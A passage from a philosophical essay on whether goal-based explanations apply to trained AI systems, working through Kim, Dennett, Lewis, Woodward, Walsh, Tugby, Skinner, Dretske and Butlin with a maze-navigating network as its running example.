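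Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, takes a middle position that is easier to apply to machines. He agrees with Davidson that a goal explanation is causal, since it identifies what made something happen, but he denies that it must be based on beliefs and desires. If someone waters a plant so that it won't die in a drought, the basic explanation refers to the plant's need, and the action results from a causal process that adapts behaviour to what the situation makes reasonable. We attribute beliefs and intentions only later, based on explanations like this.

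On Stout's account, one could say that the mouse turned left because that was the way to the cheese, without first finding a belief in the network. But the explanation holds only if the process adapts to where the cheese is, and the network that Langosco and colleagues trained would fail that condition when the cheese moved.

### Kim's exclusion argument

In 1989 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim returned to Malcolm's problem, and over the following years he developed what philosophers call the exclusion argument. One version has these steps:

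1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Having a certain goal is not identical with having any physical property.
3. If an event has one sufficient cause, nothing else that is present at the same time causes it too, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two gunmen shoot a man at once and either bullet would have killed him.
4. Behaviour isn't regularly overdetermined in this way.
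5. So having a goal doesn't cause any behaviour.

In the mouse's case, the pixels and weights are sufficient for the left turn. Having the cheese as a goal isn't the same as having these weights, because a network with quite different weights could have the same goal. If the goal were also a cause, every move would have two independent causes that always happened to agree, which would be odd. Kim's argument therefore implies that the goal causes nothing. Unlike Malcolm, Kim doesn't need to claim that the mouse would have turned left without the goal.

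Kim himself thought that one could often avoid the conclusion by giving up step 2. If we define a goal by what it does, then the goal in each system is whatever does that. In this network, the goal would be certain weights, and since those weights cause the turn, so does the goal. The drawback is that two networks with the same goal may have nothing in common except that both fit the definition.

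The exclusion argument would also rule out explanations that nobody wants to give up. The voltages in the computer's chips are sufficient for the left turn, and the weights aren't identical with any particular pattern of voltages, because the same network can run on different chips. So by the same reasoning, the weights cause nothing. We can avoid this conclusion by identifying the weights in each computer with the voltages that store them, but then we can treat the goal the same way. The argument therefore gives no reason to accept the programmer's explanation and reject the onlooker's. Some philosophers who define causes by interventions reject step 3.

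### A square peg and a cracked flask

Hilary Putnam's 1975 example of a peg concerns explanation more than causation. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid square peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its diagonal is about 1.33 inches (15/16 × √2). In principle, someone could instead deduce this result from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be a bad explanation, if it was one at all. It hides the role of shape among irrelevant details, and it applies only to this peg, while the explanation by shape applies to a peg of any rigid material.

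"It turned left because that was the way to the cheese" could likewise be a better explanation than the millions of multiplications, because it would also cover mazes with different walls and networks with different weights. But the peg only shows that a higher-level explanation can be better, not that any given one is true. The peg's width can be measured before anyone tries it in a hole. In the network of Langosco and colleagues, the right higher-level fact was that left was the way to the corner, and the cheese would have been irrelevant.

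Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted, around 1990, that the lower-level property may be the only one that causes the effect, but argued that a higher-level property can still explain it by "programming for" it. The higher-level property does this when its presence ensures that some lower-level property is there to produce the effect. The term also applies outside software, as when boiling water cracks a sealed flask. Particular molecules strike the glass hard enough to break its bonds, and the temperature doesn't strike it as well. But at that temperature, other molecules would have broken the glass if those hadn't. Someone who knew only the paths of the actual molecules wouldn't know this.

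On this view, the mouse's goal programs for the left turn. The multiplications produce the turn, and the goal makes it likely that some multiplications or other will favour the move that leads to the cheese, whatever the colours of the walls. This is likely but not certain, because the network that Mini and colleagues studied often failed to reach the cheese.

A more serious worry is that the explanation could become empty. If "has the cheese as its goal" only means "has something in it that makes it go to the cheese", it explains the turn no better than Ducasse's opium law explains sleep. Explaining the broken flask by its temperature avoids this problem, because a thermometer measures the temperature independently of whether the glass breaks. A goal would need similar independent evidence, either from inside the network or from its behaviour in other mazes.

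### Dennett's three stances

From 1971 onwards, Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances one can take to predict what a system will do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from the system's material and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the system works as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. For the maze program, one would refer to the voltages in the physical stance, the layers of the network in the design stance and the cheese in the intentional stance.

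Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he argued that the stance works because it picks out real patterns in behaviour. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description may have exceptions, and two observers may prefer different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate.

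The figures from Mini and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Listing their network's choices between cheese and corner in 5,000 mazes takes 5,000 bits, one per maze. The rule "it goes to the cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Using that rule and an ideal code for the exceptions shortens the list to about 4,320 bits. The model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time and shortens the list to about 3,360 bits, plus a little for the model itself. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, though the cheese rule saves less than 14%.

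Critics object that a description can be useful for prediction without identifying what causes the behaviour. Suppose someone records the trained program's moves in a thousand mazes and stores them in a table. A second program looks up the maze and makes the stored move. We can predict both programs equally well in those mazes by taking the intentional stance. But nothing in the second program keeps track of the cheese, and editing one entry changes the mouse's move only in that maze. Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue against purely behavioural tests of intelligence. Dennett could reply that a table for every possible maze would be too big to build, so in practice anything we can predict so widely must work in some more flexible way. That may be true, but successful prediction is then evidence about the mechanism, and the goal statement depends on what that mechanism is. Researchers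 have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea.

### How people explain a self-driving car

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied which explanations people give and prefer. They made short animated films of 14 traffic scenes, viewed from above, such as one in which a blue car turns right and then stops for pedestrians. Fifty-four people each watched seven films and learned where the blue car was going. Half read that it was self-driving, and the others only that it was a car. Everyone then described what the car did and answered three questions: why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (the teleological prompt), how the situation influenced it (the mechanistic prompt), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (the counterfactual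 prompt).

A separate group of 382 people rated 986 of the answers, leaving out the plain descriptions. Each person saw one scene and scored 13 answers from 1 to 5 for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. The researchers averaged these scores to measure quality. In their statistical model, answers to the teleological prompt scored 0.09 higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt, and answers to the mechanistic prompt scored 0.10 higher. The margins of error were almost the same, so neither of the two clearly beat the other. Earlier experiments with simple algorithms had favoured counterfactuals. In one of them, people who wanted to know why an app judged a drinker to be over the legal limit preferred "if the person had drunk 3 units" to "drinking 5 units caused it".

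The raters also scored how much each answer concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. By their judgment, 73% of the answers mixed at least two kinds of explanation, so the prompts hadn't separated the kinds cleanly. Answers that scored higher for goals were rated higher for quality whichever prompt they answered, and the goal score predicted quality better than either of the other two.

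These results call for some caution. The same people gave both scores, so someone who liked an answer may have raised both of its scores. Nobody had told the raters where the car was going, so an answer that mentioned the car's goal could give them new information. The counterfactual prompt was a request for changes to the scene, which isn't quite the same as a request for an explanation.

Telling writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference to the ratings of their answers. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people don't hesitate to attribute beliefs and desires to autonomous vehicles. But the questions asking raters about satisfaction, completeness and detail always called the vehicle a self-driving car, so the experiment didn't test whether raters judge goal explanations differently when they think a person is driving.

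The experiments show what people find explanatory, not what is true of the car. The blue car was an animation that followed the researchers' scenario, so there was no driving software for an explanation to be right or wrong about. People may still care about causes when they accept a goal explanation. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, started from Wright's analysis and ran five experiments on when people accept explanations by function. Participants accepted them only when the function had helped cause what was being explained, and some also wanted the process to fit a general pattern. If people understand goal explanations of cars in the same way, "it stopped to let them cross" is a claim about what caused the stop, and it could satisfy people and still be false.

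## Counterfactual accounts of causes and of goals, from 1973

If "it turned left to get the cheese" is a claim about causes, we need to know what it means for something to happen because of something else. One answer, which uses counterfactuals, is that the mouse turned left because of something if it would not have turned left without that thing. Philosophers have also used counterfactuals to say what it is to have a goal. For example, the mouse might have the cheese as its goal if it would go to the cheese wherever someone put it. A good theory of causes could still leave us without a theory of goals, though the two uses of counterfactuals are easy to confuse.

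### Lewis's theory of causes

Hume offered a counterfactual as a paraphrase of his regularity definition of cause. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) argued that the counterfactual is a different and more promising theory. He thought regularity theories tend not to distinguish the causes of an event from its effects, or from by-products of its real causes.

Lewis uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone, to define when a counterfactual is true. "If *A* had happened, *C* would have happened" is true if some world with both *A* and *C* is closer to the actual world than any world with *A* but not *C*. (It is also trivially true if *A* is impossible.) A world is closer the more it resembles ours overall, in its particular facts and in its laws of nature. Lewis doesn't say exactly how to weigh these against each other. He thinks that similarity is vague, and that this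 makes causation vague too.

When events *c* and *e* have both happened, *e* depends causally on *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*. More generally, *c* is a cause of *e* if a chain of such dependences leads from *c* to *e*. The mouse's turn depends on the program's scores, and the scores depend on the click that started the run, so the click is one cause of the turn. Lewis intends the definition to be this broad and does not explain why people single out one cause as *the* cause.

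In each step of dependence, the cause and effect must also be distinct events. In a postscript to *Causation*, Lewis counts two events as distinct if they have nothing in common, so neither can be part of the other. Without this requirement, the left turn would count as a cause of the whole run, since that run could not have happened without it.

The theory would also fail if we could reason back from an effect to its cause. Suppose a working barometer had given a higher reading. Lewis thinks it sounds better to say that the barometer would have been wrong than that the air pressure would have been higher, because a world with one faulty barometer is closer to ours than a world with different weather. Normally, the closest world without a given event matches ours until just before the event, then departs from it through a small violation of our laws. Without such a violation, if the laws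 are deterministic, even the slightest change in the present would require a different past all the way back.

This rule prevents getting the cheese from counting as a cause of the turn. Suppose the mouse turns left and gets the cheese ten moves later. In the closest world where it doesn't get the cheese, nothing changes until the last moment, when the cheese vanishes or the mouse stops one square short. The mouse still turns left in that world, so it is false that it wouldn't have turned left if it hadn't got the cheese.

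Hume required causes to come before their effects, but Lewis refused to add this requirement. He thought it would exclude legitimate physical hypotheses about backward causation and trivialize any definition of the direction of time by the direction of causation. The requirement also would not stop a by-product from counting as a cause if it came before the effect, as when a program prints the message "LEFT" just before each left turn.

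### What the left turn depends on

According to Wright's formula, the mouse turns left for the sake of the cheese if it turns left because turning left tends to bring it to the cheese. A tendency isn't an event, and Lewis discusses only causation between events, though he accepts that other things can be causes. We can still apply his test by asking whether the mouse would have turned left if turning left did not tend to bring it to the cheese.

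One candidate is the tendency in the present maze. The program reads the picture, computes its scores and moves the mouse left. Suppose someone drops a wall across the left-hand passage just after the program has read the picture. Turning left no longer leads to the cheese, but the mouse still turns left. Lewis's rule favours this kind of world because it matches ours for as long as possible. So the turn doesn't depend on whether left leads to the cheese at the moment of turning.

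The turn does depend on the past. If the cheese had always been in the bottom-right corner during training, the network would have learned different weights, and the mouse would have kept going right. The turn doesn't depend on how much electricity earlier left turns used, because that didn't affect the weights. The "because" in Wright's formula therefore holds for the history of left turns but not for this turn's current tendency.

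However, if someone drops the wall *before* the program reads the picture, the program may send the mouse another way. If it would, the earlier layout of the maze is a cause of the turn. But the layout affects the turn only through the picture, and only if the network responds to the part of the picture that shows it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese in plain view, their network still took the mouse to the corner.

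That result also shows that one can't infer a goal from the training history alone. If the cheese had been elsewhere in training, the rewards would have been there too, and the mouse would presumably have learned to go there. So the mouse's turns depend on where the cheese was in training, even though the mouse runs past the cheese.

### When either of two rewards would have been enough

A cause can bring about something that would have happened without it. Imagine that programmers plan to train the mouse in two stages. On Monday they reward it for reaching the cheese, which always lies in the top-right corner. They plan to remove the cheese on Tuesday and reward the mouse for reaching the corner. Either stage would be enough to teach it to turn left at the junction. On Monday evening an automatic check finds that the mouse already reaches the corner in every test maze. The check cancels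 Tuesday's training, and the computer copies Monday's weights into the finished program.

Without Monday's training, Tuesday's would have gone ahead and the mouse would still have turned left. The turn therefore doesn't depend on the cheese rewards, although they plainly produced it. Lewis calls this preemption, and it is why he defines causation by a chain of dependences. Monday evening's copying depends on Monday's training, and the turn depends on the copying, because by then the check has cancelled Tuesday's training. This chain connects the cheese rewards to the turn, while the plan for Tuesday has no such connection to it.

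On Lewis's account, in the closest world without the copying, Monday's training still takes place and only the copying fails. To argue that Monday's training wouldn't have happened either, and so Tuesday's would have gone ahead, is to repeat the mistake of reasoning from the barometer to the weather.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about the adequacy of this treatment of preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision, which he first published in 2000. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, disputes the widely held view that preemption refutes even the simplest counterfactual analysis, and calls the debate about how to respond premature.

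The case is harder if the mouse always gets one reward for the cheese and another for the corner on the same move, and either would have been enough to teach it to turn left. Neither reward prevents the other from having its effect. Lewis declines to discuss such symmetrical cases because he has no firm opinions about them to test a theory against. That is reasonable in a paper on causation, but it means we can't use his theory to decide whether the mouse turns left because of the cheese rewards or the corner rewards. It seems most natural to say that the two together produced the habit. If so, the history gives no reason to pick either the cheese or the corner over the other as the goal.

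### Woodward's interventions and Walsh's goals

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward based a theory of causal explanation on possible experiments. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) counts it among the dominant accounts of scientific explanation. Woodward treats causes and effects as variables. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if, in some background conditions, an ideal intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Such an intervention sets the value of *X* and affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*. For example, intervening on a barometer's reading by moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the weather. AI researchers have since used the same idea in causal diagrams of agents.

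Woodward also requires the relation between *X* and *Y* to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions. For example, with the pointer at 10, a setting of 20 and *k* = 0.5, the pointer machine moves the pointer by 5. If someone changes only the setting, the pointer moves by 10 for a setting of 30 and by −5 for a setting of 0. The formula holds for all three settings, so the setting is a cause of the move.

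Denis Walsh argues that goals have a similar relation to behaviour and so can explain it without being causes. In *Mechanism and purpose* (2011), he holds that a scientific explanation needs both an invariance relation and a description that makes sense of it. A mechanistic explanation describes how a mechanism produces its effect. In a teleological explanation, the invariance is between goal and means, and the description shows how the means contribute to the goal. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) states the counterfactual that if the goal were different, the means would differ systematically, other things being equal. Nahas illustrates this with William James's contrast between iron filings and Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo finds a way round whatever separates him from Juliet.

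Walsh concludes that mechanistic and teleological explanations are each complete and that neither can replace the other without loss. He therefore rejects Kim's principle that one complete explanation of an event excludes any other. Nahas thinks that Wright's "because" can also be read this way. Wright denied in 1968 that teleological expressions can be translated into causal ones, and Nahas takes him to mean that a consequence can explain behaviour simply by being its goal. On the usual reading, a consequence explains behaviour only because consequences of that kind have also been causes, as past cheese was.

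It is hard to say exactly what changes when the goal changes. In the pointer machine, it could be the setting, but the setting is a present physical state and an ordinary cause of the move. It could instead be the later outcome, but if someone clamps the pointer at 30 after its first move, the outcome is different and the first move is still 5. Only the setting passes Woodward's test. On Woodward's view, as Franklin-Hall (2014) describes it in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, explaining an outcome means at least giving information about its causes, and possible interventions define what a cause is, so anything that passes the test is a cause. Walsh could reply that a goal is neither the setting nor the outcome, but he would then need to say how someone could change it.

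Nahas, who defends Walsh's general approach, accepts that it takes goals for granted instead of showing how a physical system could have one. Nahas argues that scientists treat other properties the same way. They characterise viscosity by how a fluid flows, without describing its molecules, and an observer can similarly see that a cat is stalking something. This argument is plausible for cats but less helpful for a trained network, because two people can watch the same run and disagree about whether the mouse was after the cheese, the corner or nothing at all.

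Walsh's explanations might also be non-causal without being teleological. For example, R. A. Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Whenever one sex is rarer, producing more of it is an advantage, so the ratio returns to one to one wherever it started. Similarly, a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Nahas says that a mouse heading for cheese at the bottom of a bowl differs from the ball because the mouse could have had another goal, or could get scared and jump out. A maze program with fixed weights is more like the ball. Someone could have trained it to go elsewhere, just as someone could have made a bowl with its lowest point elsewhere.

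### If a mouse appeared

Many philosophers who use counterfactuals to define goals are trying to explain how a system can have a goal it fails to reach. Scheffler's cat catches nothing at the empty mousehole, but we can still ask what it would do if a mouse came out. Tugby thinks counterfactuals are probably the best hope for defining goals by patterns of behaviour. On a counterfactual account, whether a system has a goal also depends on what the system is like now, so a machine that came together by accident could have one.

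In the simplest version, the cat's crouch is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out of the hole, adjusting its behaviour as necessary. Tugby compares this with attempts to define dispositions by counterfactuals, such as "a glass is fragile if it would break when struck". He finds that the two kinds of definition face very similar counterexamples.

C. B. Martin published one of these in 1994, against the view that a wire is live if and only if current would flow through any conductor that touched it. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, yet no current would flow. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition just when it is about to take effect. In Tugby's example, the fink is the cat's owner, who would offer it salmon the moment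 a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, although it had been crouching to catch one. Lowell Nissen had used a similar example in 1981, of someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

A program that keeps learning as it runs could have the same problem. Moving the cheese to test whether the mouse would follow it might alter the weights that had made the mouse go to cheese.

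In 1997 Lewis proposed a revised definition of dispositions, meant to handle finks. Finks generally work by changing some intrinsic property of the thing, such as the structure that makes a glass fragile. Roughly, on Lewis's definition, a thing is disposed to give a response if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response, provided that the thing kept the property for long enough. Tugby adapts this to the cat by supposing that a mouse appears and that the cat keeps certain physical and psychological properties for a while. The salmon then no longer matters, because it works by changing those properties.

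The repair works well for a program, since we can hold its weights fixed. It is harder to apply to the cat, because we must specify which of the cat's properties to hold fixed. If one of them is the desire to catch a mouse, the definition relies on the kind of concept it was supposed to replace.

### The bird that only wounds its prey

In other counterexamples, the object itself doesn't change. Enough uranium in one place is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it by absorbing radiation, without altering the uranium's intrinsic properties. Philosophers call the rods an antidote, or a mask, because they stop a disposition from showing itself. In mimicry, something else produces the usual effect of a disposition that the object lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but striking it makes a noise that annoys a man nearby so much that he tears the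 dish apart. The dish would break if struck, so a simple counterfactual definition wrongly counts it as fragile.

Tugby finds both problems in an example that Douglas Ehring published in 1984. A bird of prey tries to kill its target but systematically misses slightly and only wounds it. If prey appeared, the bird would wound it, so the counterfactual definition implies that wounding is its goal. The bird's behaviour mimics that of a bird with that goal. The case becomes a mask if the prey casts strange shadows that disorientate the bird. Holding the bird's own properties fixed doesn't help in either version.

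Tugby also treats Scheffler's bowl of cream as a possible case of mimicry, but it raises a different difficulty from the bird. The cat really is disposed to go for cream, so it isn't imitating a disposition it lacks. But it isn't crouching at the mousehole to get cream. An accurate list of everything the cat would pursue may not show which item explains what it is doing now. It helps to ask a counterfactual question about causes, namely whether the cat would still be crouching there if whatever makes it pursue a given item were missing. It presumably would if the missing cause were the one for cream, but perhaps not if it were the one for mice. Answering the question requires some knowledge of what is inside the cat.

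### Obstacles and proportions

One could try to exclude all these cases by adding "if nothing prevented it". Andrew Woodfield considered a condition of this kind in 1976, on behalf of theories like Braithwaite's. The cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles, and salmon and strange shadows count as obstacles. Tugby objects that we then need to know what an obstacle is. Nobody could list them all, because there may be no end to them. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. By that standard, a stone on a beach is directed at the Moon, since it would get there unless something prevented it.

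Tugby considers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions one of the more promising recent proposals. Roughly, a thing is disposed to do *M* in conditions *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of the cases in which *C* holds. The cat therefore has to catch the mouse only in enough of the cases where one appears, so an occasional piece of salmon doesn't affect whether it has the disposition.

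We can count the cases for a maze program that always steers the mouse to the top-right corner. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in that corner, the mouse gets it every time. If the cheese is in a random square, the mouse gets it only when it lies on the route. Whether the mouse gets the cheese in a "suitable proportion" of cases therefore depends on which mazes we include. The definition becomes trivial again if we can choose the mazes and the proportion separately for each system to get the answer we already believe. Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality, among other problems with the proposal.

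Counting also doesn't help when a system always fails. Ehring's bird always wounds its prey but never kills it. The pointer machine with *k* = 2.5 swings farther and farther from 20 unless it starts exactly there. The proposal allows for failures caused by bad luck, but these systems fail because of how they work.

### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby thinks the difficulties with counterfactual definitions are a good reason to take the opposite view seriously, that certain counterfactuals are true of a system because it is goal-directed. He doesn't claim to have proved that every such definition must fail. The cat would normally chase a mouse because it is after one, and the salmon shows only that the chase isn't guaranteed. On this view, goal-directedness is a power, a real disposition that no purely mechanistic description can replace. A power is directed at a certain result even if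 that result never occurs, so goals that a system never reaches pose no special problem.

Powers of this kind are supposed to be found throughout nature. Tugby points out, for instance, that people often define mass by its gravitational and inertial powers. He suggests that a goal-directed power is one that a complex system can exercise from different starting points and despite obstacles. This keeps the ideas of plasticity and persistence, but no longer uses them to define goals in non-teleological terms. It also leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be, and with a low enough threshold, nearly every power would be goal-directed.

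Philosophers explain the direction of a power in several ways. Some compare it with thought, which can be about things that don't exist. Others treat it as a relation between properties. Kroll takes being directed at an end as basic and identifies dispositions with states that are directed in this way. Tugby doesn't choose between these views. He admits it is unclear whether a theory of powers can account for impossible goals. It would be strange, for instance, to say that someone trying to trisect an angle with compass and ruler has a power to do it.

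A reductionist can reply that failure to define a term doesn't show that it names something basic. Probably nobody could define "traffic jam" by the positions and speeds of cars in a way that survived every counterexample, but it doesn't follow that a jam has an irreducible power to delay people. Tugby partly anticipates this reply. He allows that lower-level powers of the parts may ground the power of the whole, but insists that grounding isn't the same as reduction. In the maze program, though, it is hard to see what the difference is. Copying the weights to another computer and running the same program there is enough to make the copy go wherever the original would have gone.

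Tugby quotes an example from Edward Feser that raises the same issue. Bears' DNA makes them furry and large, and therefore good mascots for football teams, but it seems to be directed only at the fur and the size. A realist about powers can say that this direction belongs to the DNA itself, while a reductionist can say that fur helped earlier bears survive and spread the DNA, whereas football had nothing to do with it. If that history accounts for the difference, the example gives no reason to add an irreducible direction.

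The reductionist can also use more than one counterfactual. Ehring's bird is a problem if we ask only how the attack ends, but we can also ask what the bird would do if the wounded animal moved or were already dead, or if the shadows disappeared. A bird that would go on striking until its prey was dead is probably not trying just to wound it. Lewis described control similarly. If I control something, then over a fairly wide range of alternatives the outcome depends on what I do, and what I do depends on which outcome I want. A defender of powers can always invent another interference, such as an owner who would call the bird away after every strike. That may defeat a definition meant for every possible system, but someone who studies one network can check for interference and run another test.

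Someone who believes in irreducible powers needs those tests as much as a reductionist does. Even if a maze network has such a power, they would still have to move the cheese and see where the mouse goes to find out whether the power is directed toward the cheese or the corner. On Tugby's view, counterfactual truths don't constitute a power but may be symptoms of it, so the tests could still be evidence of its direction.

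## Learning from past outcomes as the cause of present behaviour, from 1976

Past outcomes could explain the behaviour of a single animal or machine through learning, as they explain bears' fur through evolution. On this proposal, the mouse turns left because similar turns led to cheese in the past, so the explanation holds even if an experimenter removes today's cheese.

### Skinner and operant behaviour

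The psychologist B. F. Skinner based his theory of behaviour on past outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hungry rat in an experimental chamber. If food arrives when the rat presses a lever while a light is on, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on. Skinner called behaviour that changes with its consequences *operant*. *Respondent* behaviour depends instead on what comes before it, as when meat makes a dog salivate.

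Critics often complained that behaviourism couldn't deal with purpose. Skinner replied in *About Behaviorism* (Chapter 4) that operant behaviour is "the very field of purpose and intention", but he didn't think explaining it required final causes. In *Science and Human Behavior* (Chapter 5), he compared learning with evolution. Reflexes evolve because they help a species survive, and operants grow stronger because of their consequences in an individual's life. He held that we can reject final causes in the same way in both cases. For example, a rat that has received food for pressing a lever keeps pressing for a while after the lever is disconnected, because the earlier food has already changed the rat.

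Ringen's 1976 paper *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism* used Charles Taylor's analysis of goals to clarify how operant behaviour differs from respondent behaviour. Suppose a rat that has learned to press a lever for food now has to pull a chain instead. The rat gradually switches to the chain, so in the long run it does what is required for food, roughly as Taylor's law demands. A dog's salivation wouldn't adapt like this, because salivating never brought the meat. But for the first few trials the rat still does what used to be required, whereas Taylor's law concerns what is required now. So Ringen seems right to have claimed only limited support for Skinner.

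In *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, Porpora (1980) argued against Ringen that operant conditioning isn't a teleological kind of explanation. He also thought that it can't explain the behaviour of higher animals simply or predict it well, and that its basic principle tacitly assumes a teleological capacity that would make the principle unnecessary if we admitted it.

In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Later, while the rats had no access to the lever, the researchers made some of them ill after eating the pellets. When these rats could press the lever again, without getting any pellets, they pressed it less than rats whose illness hadn't followed the pellets. No press had ever made them ill, so their history of rewarded presses doesn't predict the drop. They must have learned something about what pressing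 leads to and combined it with what they had learned about the pellets. Past causes are still enough to explain the drop, since the illness came before the test, but the explanation requires more than a strengthened habit.

Ringen (1993) later changed the classification, holding in *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences* that reinforcement and natural selection belong to a third kind of process, selection, which is neither mechanistic nor teleological. Part of this dispute is about the word "teleological". The rat's presses qualify if it means that behaviour occurs because of what behaviour of that kind tends to bring about, but they may not if it means that a mind has the outcome in view beforehand. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, still defends the view that reinforcement works without foresight. He attributes the continuing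 controversy to explanations that reintroduce the mind, and perhaps to the unfortunate connotations of the word "selection".

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

Skinner explained behaviour without relying on what happens inside the animal. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), used learning to explain how an internal state could cause a movement because of what it stands for. It isn't obvious that this ever happens. In one of his examples, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. The glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the singing, and would have broken even if her words had meant nothing. Nerve signals might likewise move a muscle by their electrical properties alone.

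Dretske distinguished a *triggering cause*, which makes something happen now, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has this effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's account with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them good to eat, and learning connects the visual state to pecking. From then on, a pellet triggers the state, which triggers a peck. The learning is the structuring cause, and it made this connection partly because the state was correlated with red pellets. If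 the state had been correlated with pebbles instead, pecking in that state would have brought no food and the connection wouldn't have formed. So the state causes pecking partly because of what it indicates. For Dretske, this means that the state now represents red pellets and the bird's pecking is an action.

In general, Dretske requires three things for a kind of output to be an action:

- the system has internal states that are correlated with some feature of its surroundings;
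- it learns to produce the output when it is in those states;
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

One can object that the correlation explains only how the connection formed. The connection is enough to produce today's peck, and a bird surgically wired the same way would peck just as well. Dretske answered by distinguishing behaviour from bodily movement. On his view, the bird's behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state produces a movement of the beak. Nerve signals explain why the beak moves, while the bird's history explains why this state produces this movement. In the maze program, the picture on the screen is the triggering cause of the left turn, and training is the structuring cause. This explains well how the program came to turn left at such junctions, although the past still affects today's turn only through the weights.

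Dennett asked in 1991 why the connection has to come from learning instead of from evolution or design. Butlin considers the simple reply that too many things would otherwise count as agents. Examples include a thermostat, which has a state that is correlated with low temperatures and turns on the heating, and the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it wouldn't persuade Rosenblueth and Wiener, who attributed purpose to machines. Butlin suggests that one might also require some independence from what the designers knew, but he mostly grants Dretske the learning requirement in order to discuss a different problem.

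Another reason Dretske excluded evolution was that natural selection explains why there are moths that dive when they hear a bat, but a moth's own genes explain why that particular moth is wired to dive. Similarly, an entrance test explains why everyone in a class can swim, but not why Anna can. The distinction is reasonable for moths but hard to apply to machines. Developers usually train one network and then copy its weights to many computers, so the program on each computer has never learned anything itself. If a program must have done its own learning in order to act, hardly any trained program in use meets the requirement.

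### An image classifier that meets Dretske's conditions

Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network published in 2012, assigns each image a probability for each of 1,000 categories. For each training image, the training process compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights to make that label more probable. After many images, some pattern of activity inside the network is correlated with pictures of pandas and causes a high probability for "panda". Training kept the weights that connect this pattern to that output because the pattern was correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet Butlin thinks it pursues no goal. It has the function of classifying images, but a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

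The AlexNet example alone won't persuade someone who disagrees about it, but Butlin also identifies a difference between how AlexNet and reinforcement learning systems learn. AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. The network's outputs during training don't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't indicate which action would have been best, and the next input depends partly on the system's last action. To do well over a whole episode, such as a run through a maze, the system must learn to reach situations where it can get more reward.

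Butlin concludes that a system is an agent with goals only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their *instrumental value*. Information about which inputs follow which outputs must influence this process, and the process must work to promote a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes. A reinforcement learner can meet this condition, because it can learn to take an unrewarded step for the sake of what it can reach afterwards. AlexNet does not meet it, because its training could not have taught it to answer "panda" in order to get an easier picture next.

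### How credit for an outcome passes back

One of Butlin's examples is a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used a method called Q-learning, which stores or computes an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the method changes the estimate as follows:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

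Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate *α* sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The term in square brackets is the temporal difference error.

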